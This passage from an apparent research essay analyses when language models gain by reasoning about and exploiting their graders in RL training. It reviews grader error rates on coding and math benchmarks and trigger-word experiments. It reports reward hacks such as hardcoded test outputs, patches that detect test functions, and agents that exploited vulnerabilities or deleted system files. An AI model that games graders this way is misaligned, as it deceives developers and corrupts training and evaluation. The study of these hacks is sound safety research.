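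The table compares these costs with the middle case's average gain of 0.48 per flawed episode. The last column gives the share of episodes that would have to be flawed for that gain to offset 100 extra tokens in every episode. This calculation leaves out mistaken exploits and any gains on sound tasks.

| Source of the cost | Reward lost per 100 tokens | Flawed episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, all outputs under 16,384 tokens | 0 | None |
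| *DAPO*, 5% of outputs in the penalty range | 0.0006 | 0.13% |
| Displaced reasoning on MathArena Apex | 0.0007 | 0.15% |
| Cut-off at a limit, with the assumptions above | 0.005 | 1.0% |
| *DAPO*, all outputs in the penalty range | 0.012 | 2.5% |
| *Video-FLAIR*, half of attempts correct | 0.020 | 4.1% |

So the penalty on extra tokens alone could put the threshold anywhere from zero to a few percent, depending on the recipe. The 100-token passage is only an example, and a model that uses 1,000 tokens to reason about the tests would incur roughly ten times the penalty wherever the penalty is linear.

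#### Tokens are often cheapest on hard tasks

Many recipes penalize length less on hard tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a way to save tokens on easy prompts and leave room for reasoning on hard ones. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on correct answers near the length limit falls as the share of attempts that solve the problem falls. Incorrect answers near the limit still get the full penalty.

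Cursor's coding agent in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has a penalty that flattens out as the work gets longer:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines thinking tokens, tool use and the number of turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. The cost of one more unit is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which falls as $x$ grows. If $q$ is 0.5, a unit added when $kx$ is 8 costs a third as much as the first. A paragraph about the tests therefore adds more to the cost of a quick fix than to that of a long debugging session.

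*FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, goes further and penalizes length only in successful attempts. If an agent searches for a gap in the tests, finds none and fails a task it would have failed anyway, the search adds no penalty. Before applying the penalty, the recipe also discards groups in which every attempt gets the same task reward, so tiny differences in length can't determine the whole update as they can in a tied group under GRPO.

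Under these recipes, the reasoning needed to find an exploit is penalized least on hard tasks, which are also where exploits gain the most. Developers have good reasons to let models think longer about hard problems, but a length penalty applies equally to reasoning about the problem and reasoning about the grader.

DeepSeek varies the penalty by setting instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes different length penalties for different reasoning modes, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* replaces the modes with an effort level $b$ from 1 to 100, which the model sees in its prompt. The penalty per token falls exponentially as $b$ rises. In a simplified analysis, the best length is the one at which one more token raises the chance of success by exactly the amount it costs:

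$$p'(\ell) = \frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}}$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the chance of solving the task with $\ell$ reasoning tokens, $k(b)$ is the penalty coefficient and $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length. The same test applies to tokens about the grader if $p$ is the chance of reward. Checking for missing tests could increase net reward at high effort even if it reduces it at low effort. Once the penalty reaches its cap, more tokens don't increase it.

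### What happens when the model is wrong about the grader?

The other main loss comes from trying to exploit a flaw that isn't there. Suppose an exploit earns 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't, and honest work on the same task passes with probability $p$. Trying the exploit is better whenever its chance of success is higher than $p$. If honest work passes 20% of the time, a model can be wrong about the grader in three of four attempts and still earn more than it would from honest work, but at a 90% pass rate it has to be right more than nine times out of ten.

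Penalties for detected attempts change this. If each failed exploit earns −0.5 instead of 0, the required chance of success is

$$q > \frac{p + 0.5}{1.5}$$

With a 20% pass rate, the requirement rises from 20% to 47%, and with a 50% pass rate, it rises from 50% to 67%. A monitor that also catches successful exploits and withholds their reward would raise the requirement further.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that failed attempts happen in large-scale training. DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacks or crash their environments by accident. Some agents used recently disclosed security vulnerabilities or obtained answers from servers that distribute software packages, and some deleted files the system needed to run. DeepSeek tightened its access controls and counted each crash as a failed attempt. It also sent a "repercussion" signal to the training system, which may lower the reward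 further.

The report doesn't give the share of hacking attempts that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate $f$, the rate of mistaken exploits on sound tasks. We can't estimate $f$ from the crashes either, since many had nothing to do with the grader.

A model that reasons about its grader may often guess wrong. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that current models don't know how developers will grade them and would struggle to work it out quickly. On this view, teaching a model a particular way of trying hard is more efficient than teaching it to reason about rewards in general. But the essay also predicts, with 75% confidence, that if a model already guessed about its rewards in every episode, training would quickly make most of the guesses correct. If so, wrong guesses would be a large drawback at first and a smaller one later.

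A commenter disputes the essay's starting point, citing an OpenAI model that tried at length to guess its reward across many environments. The author replies that the prompts in those environments pushed the model towards guessing. Neither establishes how accurate the guesses were, which is what matters for $f$.

A model can also lose reward without attempting an exploit. Carlsmith notes that training may punish a schemer for thinking too much about opportunities to escape, because this takes attention away from the task. In a related argument, Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for the eventual pay and the other because they love stacking bricks. The one who loves it may well be better at it, having developed tastes and habits that suit the work. By analogy, a model that thinks mainly about its score might write worse code than one with a feel for good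 code. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

### When does thinking about the grader help on sound tasks?

The benefit $b$ in the formula depends largely on how often task descriptions leave out something that the grader checks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives some evidence that such omissions are a practical problem. DeepSeek uses agents to build coding tasks automatically, and a separate agent inspects each task for mismatches between the description and what the grader checks. If a mismatch gets through, a model that follows the description literally may fail, while one that considers what a test would probably check may pass.

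A modest share of vague tasks would offset the losses from token use and mistaken exploits. In the middle case, those losses total 0.015 per honestly graded episode. Suppose that considering the tests raises the pass rate by 25 percentage points on vague tasks and doesn't help on the rest. If 6% of honestly graded episodes have a vague description, the average benefit is also 0.015 per episode.

A model may also benefit from considering how a program will read its answer, because it can choose a safer format, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5" in the earlier example. *DAPO* removed much of this risk by using a language model to rewrite math problems so that the answer was always an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new problem asked for $a+b+c$. When answers are this easy to check, there is little left to gain from reasoning about the grader.

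When there are length limits, an agent can also benefit from paying some attention to how scoring works. In *FrogNano*, an agent that solves the task but runs into a limit earns 0.5, so one that tracks its remaining budget and finishes in time can earn up to twice as much. Whether this counts as grader-directed reasoning depends on whether the prompt states the limit, since keeping to a stated limit is part of the task.

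A model may also get much of the benefit without thinking about a grader. Reasoning about what the user most likely wants will often resolve a vague instruction the same way as reasoning about what the tests require. So $b$ should include only the extra benefit of reasoning about the tests, which is largest when passing them requires something no user would care about. Habit can also produce the benefit, as it did for the policy that learned to answer in Chinese.

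## How common are exploitable errors in the graders now in use?

Whether these costs outweigh the gains depends on $e$, the share of episodes with an exploitable error. Published error rates for graders range from below 1% to above 80%, partly because studies measure different things. A study can measure the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts, the share of tasks on which it accepts at least one wrong output, or $e$ itself, the share of episodes in which the current policy can reach such an output.

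Suppose 25 of 100 test suites have a gap. On 20 of those tasks, the only wrong programs that pass are so contrived that the policy would never write one. On the other five, a wrong program as simple as plain subtraction passes. If the policy attempts all tasks equally often, $e$ is 5%, not 25%. The share of wrong outputs accepted could be even lower, since most of the policy's wrong programs may still fail the tests.

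### Three rates for the same tests

Zhang's study of MBPP, the set of short Python problems, has enough data to estimate all three for one group of tests. The table counts a program as wrong if it fails the extended tests. The first and last rows describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training, and the middle row comes from 16 programs per task that Zhang sampled before training.

| What is counted | Share |
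|---|---|
| Wrong programs that the original tests accept | About 18% |
| Training tasks with at least one such program among the samples | 31% |
| Training episodes in which the policy earned reward for such a program | 8.8% |

The figure people usually quote from this study, 15.3%, uses yet another denominator, the sampled programs that passed the original tests. It is the share of those programs that failed the extended tests.

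The extended tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. In most of the other cases, the extended tests had rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs or run out of time. The confirmed share was 68.8% at first and fell with each round of checking. For two other small models, the confirmed share was 45.4% and 62.8%.

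The policy earned reward for a wrong program in about 4.2% of episodes. This probably underestimates $e$, because it leaves out episodes on the same tasks in which the policy submitted something else. If the policy could find the gap in every task that the samples flagged, $e$ would be about 31%.

The errors are also much more common on the flagged tasks, where 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to suspect code.

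### How often do tests for coding agents accept a wrong patch?

MBPP problems take a few lines of code. Coding agents train on larger tasks, often built from real software projects. The agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) and earns reward if the project's tests pass. Researchers have audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, more than any other benchmark of this kind.

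Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 of its tasks. The attacker saw the problem description, the tests a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem. Rajan called a task hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the project's fix on some input.

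| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the description mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The last column applies the stricter test, because a patch that differs only on inputs nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative. Some exploits were blatant. One patch returned the exact text a test expected, and another changed its behavior only when it detected particular test functions running.

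Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an older result from this audit, in which a wrong patch passed on 28.5% of tasks, or 18.4% with a single attempt. Rajan has since lowered the overall rate to 22.4%, after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable passed only with the correct fix. Correct fixes are easy to mistake for exploits. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

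Attacks show what the tests permit, but ordinary models may never submit anything like them, so Rajan also checked patches that agents had written while trying to solve the task. One source was SWE-smith, a public collection of successful attempts that its creators used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Of 873 accepted patches whose code differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the description mentions. A model reviewing these differences judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong, and other ways of combining the model reviews gave 6.4% to 10.5%. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, two similar collections. No person labeled these cases. The rates are shares of accepted patches, so the shares of all episodes would be lower.

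The difference between attacks and ordinary use is also large on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Two attack attempts, one blind and one with access to the tests, produced exploits for 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). The patch check skipped tasks whose tests had already been repaired, so the two rates don't cover the same tasks. The 12 wrong patches came from eight tasks for which the attacks had apparently produced no exploit.

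These low rates also depend on a strict standard of proof. Rajan required both a difference in behavior on a stated requirement and agreement among three model reviews. TestJack, another audit, writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate, and it rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but the gap is so wide that the rate of wrong passes on real coding tasks is still poorly known.

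Public leaderboard scores don't settle how common exploitable errors are. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arises because the hackable tasks are all ones that a model can pass. After matching for this and pooling three attack runs, Rajan still found a modest effect of weak tests (p = 0.014).

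### Which faults did OpenAI's audits find?

Two well-known audits mostly concern false negatives, where a grader rejects a correct solution. One of them, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), covers the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as function names, and in 18.8% they checked for unrequested features. These faults make the benchmark harder than it should be, but a model can't exploit them by submitting a wrong patch.

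These faults could still reward reasoning about the grader, through the benefit $b$ of guessing what it checks. The audited faults affect at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If the same share of a training set were faulty, and considering the tests raised the pass rate on those tasks by 10 percentage points, the average gain would be about 0.016, slightly more than the 0.015 that grader-directed reasoning loses on honest tasks in the middle case. The 10 points are an assumption, and an arbitrary function name may be impossible to guess. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could recall the name without reasoning about the tests.

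SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (2026) describes a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. One of the four kinds of fault was overly strict tests, which again reject correct solutions, so the 30% figure is not the rate of exploitable errors.

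Repairing one kind of error in a benchmark may leave the other kind in place. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 tasks. Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One exploit was a program that was supposed to rewrite queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### How often do agents take a shortcut that is always there?

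*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gupta and Joshi give 22.3% as the top of the range, but that figure comes from harder versions of the tasks.

These rates shouldn't be used for $e$. All the tasks contained shortcuts, so the benchmark measures how often a model takes one and gives little evidence of how often real graders allow one. It also counts actions in the log whether or not they raised the model's score. For example, a model that reads a file of precomputed answers counts as exploiting the task even if its final answer is correct.

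The harder versions increased the gain from an exploit because they needed more honest work while the available shortcuts stayed the same. The median successful solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, as the break-even formula would predict. But none of these models was training on the tasks, so the increase reflects habits or reasoning they already had.

To close the shortcuts, Thaman protected the files used for grading, checked intermediate steps and restricted what the agent could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

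### Answer checkers reject too much, and judging models accept too much

Math answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a key by fixed rules, rarely accept a wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, usually with an unexpected format, notation or language.

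One exception is a checker that accepts any answer that is off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or larger. This error is perfectly systematic, but a policy would gain very little from exploiting it, because doing so requires knowing the answer almost exactly.

Language models used as judges usually err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Any policy can produce a stock phrase, so these errors are among the most exploitable measured in a grader.

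For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to mark as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges used in training, wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its judgments on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. These are percentages of all judgments, including those on criteria the response met, so the judges accepted a higher percentage of the unmet criteria.

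Each such error adds little to the reward. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, wrongly crediting one adds 0.05, compared with 1 for a wrong program that passes its tests. But a policy may find several such errors on every question, and under GRPO even a small difference in reward can determine the update when the rewards in a group are otherwise equal.

#### The error rate can rise during training

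Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model against each judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures are not error rates for all criteria, because they cover only those that the judge had just begun to credit.

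The judge never changed, but the policy had moved toward answers that the judge overrates, such as those that meet only half of a two-part requirement or mention the right topic without making the required claim. The number of these mistakes grew during training, but their mix hardly changed. That looks more like a policy repeating a few kinds of answers that score well than one searching for new weaknesses, though the study didn't test for reasoning about the judge. Zhang found no such growth on MBPP.

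### What can fuzzing reveal before training?

Developers can look for errors before a policy finds them. In *fuzzing*, a program generates many unusual inputs and records how the software under test handles them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to graders. The program starts with a task whose answer is known and generates outputs with a particular flaw, such as a contradiction or code that prints the answer instead of returning it. It then runs each output through both the original grader and a stricter version. If only the original accepts an output, it may have a gap, and the output often suggests how to fix it.

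In one test, the widely used open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray had labeled wrong. All 10 contained the expected value in ordinary prose, without the final-answer marker that Ray's rules required. Whether accepting them is an error depends on what the developer wants. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it handled fewer formats, so it could reject more correct answers in training.

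Fuzzing can also give a false impression of safety. A tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 faulty outputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The result doesn't show whether the tool would reject a readable output with the wrong content.

Fuzzing cannot estimate $e$ either. In Ray's main experiments, graders with deliberately inserted bugs accepted 56% to 87% of wrong outputs, but those figures reflect the mix of flaws Ray chose to generate. On math and structured-data tasks, a search program that drew on a fixed pool of templates found an exploit within four attempts in every trial. A language model does not draw on those templates, so it may never write some of the outputs they produce, or it may find a flaw that none of them covers.

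Sampling from the model that will be trained gives a better forecast of grader errors. Zhang's 16 samples per task predicted fairly well where errors would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests. Repairs also need checking. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix.

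### Are current error rates above break-even?

The next table lists the measurements closest to $e$ alongside some results of deliberate attacks. The break-even rates in the four earlier cases were 0.4% for the careful reasoner, 3.1% for the middle case, 21% for the clumsy reasoner, and below zero for the case where guessing helps on honest tasks.

| Measurement | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, leading models | 0.9% | Passing patches |
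| Open-SWE-Traces | 2.3% | Accepted patches |
| MBPP, after the audit | 4.2% | All episodes |
| R2E-Gym | 5.4% | Accepted patches |
| SWE-smith | 6.9% | Accepted patches |
| DeepSWE, attacked | 8.0% | Tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro, second version, attacked | 23% | Tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified, attacked without the fix | 32% | Tasks |

If half of all attempts pass, the 6.9% for SWE-smith becomes about 3.5% of episodes, which is close to the middle case's threshold. The 0.9% for DeepSWE becomes 0.45%, which is close to the careful reasoner's threshold. Only attacks give rates above the clumsy reasoner's threshold of 21%. So errors in current coding graders seem common enough to favor a model that reasons with little compute and is seldom wrong about the grader, but too rare to favor a clumsy one. The evidence for the middle case is mixed.

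Even the rates from ordinary attempts only approximate $e$. They miss episodes in which a gap existed but the agent didn't use it. They also include honest mistakes, which earn reward without any reasoning about the grader.

Results from a determined attacker overstate how many exploits a policy in training can find. Rajan told the attacker to find an exploit and showed it the tests, which such a policy often can't see. Hiding the project's fix cut the rate at which Sonnet 5.5 found exploits from 57.8% to 32.0%. The attacker's skill also matters, since Sonnet 4 found far fewer exploits with the same information.

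A static sample can also underestimate grader errors. Sixteen programs per task are too few to catch a rare error, especially on hard problems where few samples pass. For one task with four passing samples and no sign of an error, Zhang calculated that up to 60% of passing programs could still be wrong. Training attempts later exposed errors in 74 tasks that had looked clean in the samples, although the overall share of suspect passes hardly changed.

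A sample taken before training also describes only the starting policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, though that study involved no reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. For coding agents on realistic tasks, they found audits but no training studies.

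## Does the error rate predict whether training takes up an exploit?

In training experiments, the overall error rate is a poor guide to whether a model learns an exploit, even though the break-even formula suggests that more grader errors make an exploit more attractive. Some models have learned well from graders that accepted half of all wrong answers, while one planted error that was rare at first destroyed a model's ability to do its task.

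### Random errors leave nothing to find

A model normally can't exploit random errors by reasoning about the grader, so they don't count towards $e$. The exception is when the grader's Youden's $J$ (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) is negative. Wrong outputs then earn more reward on average than correct ones, and a model that noticed this would gain by being wrong on purpose.

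Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy should therefore rise if $J$ is positive, drift if it is zero and fall if it is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suites' verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

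| Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

In the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this difference. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, with groups of eight, the average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by 0.75 if all errors are false negatives, but by only 0.60 if all are false positives.

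In theory, random errors with a positive $J$ only slow training, and accuracy eventually reaches the same level as with a perfect grader. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to confirm this. The prediction assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, which many training recipes include, accuracy settles at a level that depends on $J$, and longer training doesn't bring it up to the level reached with a perfect grader.

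Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show how much random grading error a model can tolerate. In one, the grader's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. These errors are fixed for each question, so a model that could identify the affected questions could earn more reward by answering them wrongly. But reasoning about the grader doesn't help if nothing in a question's text reveals whether its verdict is reversed.

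This tolerance has several exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, flipping the verdicts of whole groups had little effect at rates up to 15%, but flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A third study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though the study's training setup may account for some of the loss.

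In the oddest exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, for which $J$ is zero and theory predicts no progress. It gained 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some suggest that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. In all of these exceptions, the errors had no pattern for a model to find.

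### What happens when a word earns the reward?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced grader errors that do have a pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts at each question. In some runs, the grader accepted every correct answer and any output that contained a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model solved at the first attempt.

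| Grader in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

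When the grader rewarded outputs containing "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled. The models learned to open with the word and then work through the sum as usual. Once nearly every output contained it, nearly all earned a reward of 1, so the policy had no differences in reward left to learn from.

With "python", accuracy collapsed. The models wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result, instead of just inserting the word into their normal working. They did this because the word already appeared in that kind of output. Training reinforced the whole pattern, including the invented result. The results were similar on OLMo3-32B and with two other training algorithms.

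Youden's $J$ does not predict this collapse. The grader never rejected a correct answer, so $J$ was 1 minus the false positive rate and could not be negative. The theory for random errors explains why training stalled with "Certainly", since $J$ approaches zero when the grader accepts almost everything. But for "python" it predicts a stall at worst, because it assumes that every wrong output is equally likely to pass.

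### Starting frequency and conditional advantage

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. They take all outputs that contain the trigger, call this set $S_t$, and average the advantages that these outputs would have under a perfect grader:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

In a group of four with two correct outputs, a perfect grader gives the correct outputs an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in one correct output and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage in that group is −1/3. A negative value means the phrase tends to appear in wrong outputs.

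They then ran about 60 experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. At the start, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
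| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct work spread and cause a plateau, even if they start out fairly rare. Among phrases associated with wrong work, common ones tend to cause a collapse and rarer ones tend to fade. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over. "Let me verify" dropped out, and the model did about as well as with a perfect grader.

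That last result is surprising because an output containing "let me verify" always earned the full reward. Its advantage was never negative, so the phrase should have spread if training strengthened each pattern according to its own reward. Training can eliminate an exploit that earns more than the average output, probably because outputs share the same network weights. An update that reinforces a correct solution without the phrase can also make the phrase less likely in other outputs.

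#### The same error can have opposite effects

A trigger has no effect if the policy never produces it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, and training went as it would have with a perfect grader. When the trigger was "Certainly", the same model did worse than the base model. When the grader accepted nearly correct answers, the Instruct model's accuracy also collapsed unless the tolerance was tiny, while the two base models only stalled.

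Some triggers are hard to produce on purpose. When the grader accepted any output whose length fell in a set range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The policy exploited the rule most when the range covered lengths around 300, which is about how long outputs become in training without grader errors.

A lower initial error rate can even lead to a worse result. One grader accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided rule probably pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

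### How often does an exploit have to pay?

Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that models did not exploit a trigger that was rewarded only half the time, because its conditional advantage was too low. The original experiments support this only for "python", which Egashira and colleagues say the models stopped exploiting when it was rewarded 50% of the time. For "Certainly" and for near misses, they say only that training improved as these were rewarded less often. The survey's explanation also conflicts with the definition of conditional advantage, which is calculated with a perfect grader and so doesn't depend on how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger.

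A simpler explanation is that the exploit earned less reward than honest work. As calculated earlier, trying an exploit is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than honest work passes. Python-like outputs were nearly always wrong, so they earned reward about as often as the grader rewarded the trigger. Ordinary outputs passed about 20% of the time at first and about 90% by the end of training without errors.

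Another experiment varied how often the exploit earned reward by replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one on every tenth or every second training step. A wrong output with the trigger then earned reward on 90% or 50% of steps, respectively.

| How "python" paid | Share of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | Collapse |
| Perfect grader on every tenth step | 90% | Slightly slower collapse |
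| At random | 80% | Long delay, but no full collapse |
| Perfect grader on every second step | 50% | No collapse |
| At random | 50% | Slight delay |

This mostly fits the comparison with honest work. An exploit that is rewarded 90% of the time does better than honest work for almost the whole run, while one rewarded 50% of the time falls behind once the policy solves half of the sums. In the run with an 80% reward rate for the exploit, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. But even a 50% reward rate is higher than the starting pass rate of 20%, so the exploit should have spread at first. Perhaps the models learned the arithmetic before it could.

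Using a perfect grader on only every tenth step also improved accuracy in the runs that would otherwise have plateaued. But in most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, which earns reward from both graders. Once every output contains the trigger, the faulty grader accepts everything and provides no training signal, so all further learning comes from the perfect grader. Starting a solution with "Certainly" loses no reward under the perfect grader, so by the break-even formula almost any reward from the faulty grader is enough to sustain it.

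In such a run, the policy would still trigger the error on nearly every task after accuracy recovered, so a developer who saw the recovery might wrongly conclude that the exploit was gone.

### False negatives can also teach an exploit

In the most extreme test of false negatives, the grader rejected every output that a language detector identified as English, so at the start it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen avoided this by switching to Chinese, and its accuracy then rose almost as it would have with a sound grader. OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused the detector to misidentify the language.

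So a false negative rate of nearly 100% delayed learning but didn't stop it, because both models could produce an output that the grader accepted. If the grader had rejected every answer to a certain kind of question, neither model would have learned anything from those questions.

Errors can also interact. One grader rejected English but rewarded "Certainly" in outputs that passed the language check. Qwen wrote in Chinese, so it rarely produced the English word. The grader only delayed Qwen's training, but OLMo collapsed completely under it.

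### When does the exploiting share grow?

The fading of "let me verify" suggests that the growth of an exploit depends on how updates to other outputs affect it. Moya and colleagues derive a condition that includes this effect. They assume that the grader accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, and they follow the *hacked share* $q$, the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong. The policy improves by small, exact steps in whatever direction increases average reward fastest. The hacked share then grows if and only if

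$$\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0$$

The subscripts $H$, $G$ and $N$ stand for accepted wrong outputs, correct outputs and rejected outputs. Each $s$ is the direction in the space of the model's weights that increases the probability of that group of outputs fastest.

*Hack bias* is the push toward exploits that comes from rewarding them directly. It can't be negative, and it grows with their share of accepted outputs. *Correctness-to-hack leakage* is the effect on exploits of learning from correct outputs. It is positive if the change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct outputs. In the clock-change task, learning to write code that runs without errors might favor plain subtraction over careful code, making the leakage positive. Learning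 the daylight-saving rule itself would probably favor careful code, making the leakage negative.

If leakage is negative, an exploit has to be common enough for hack bias to outweigh it. Rearranging the condition gives the share it needs:

$$q > \frac{-\,(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}{\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}$$

The simplest case is a policy that chooses among three outputs, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable weight for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. The exploit and the correct output earn the same reward, but the more common one grows relative to the other. In a language model, where outputs share weights, leakage can have either sign and the threshold could take any value, including a negative one.

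This may be why "let me verify", which started at a frequency of 5.9%, faded, while "reason step by", which started at 12.8%, took over. But Egashira and colleagues didn't measure leakage, and they used a different training algorithm from the one in the derivation.

#### Runs from different starting shares

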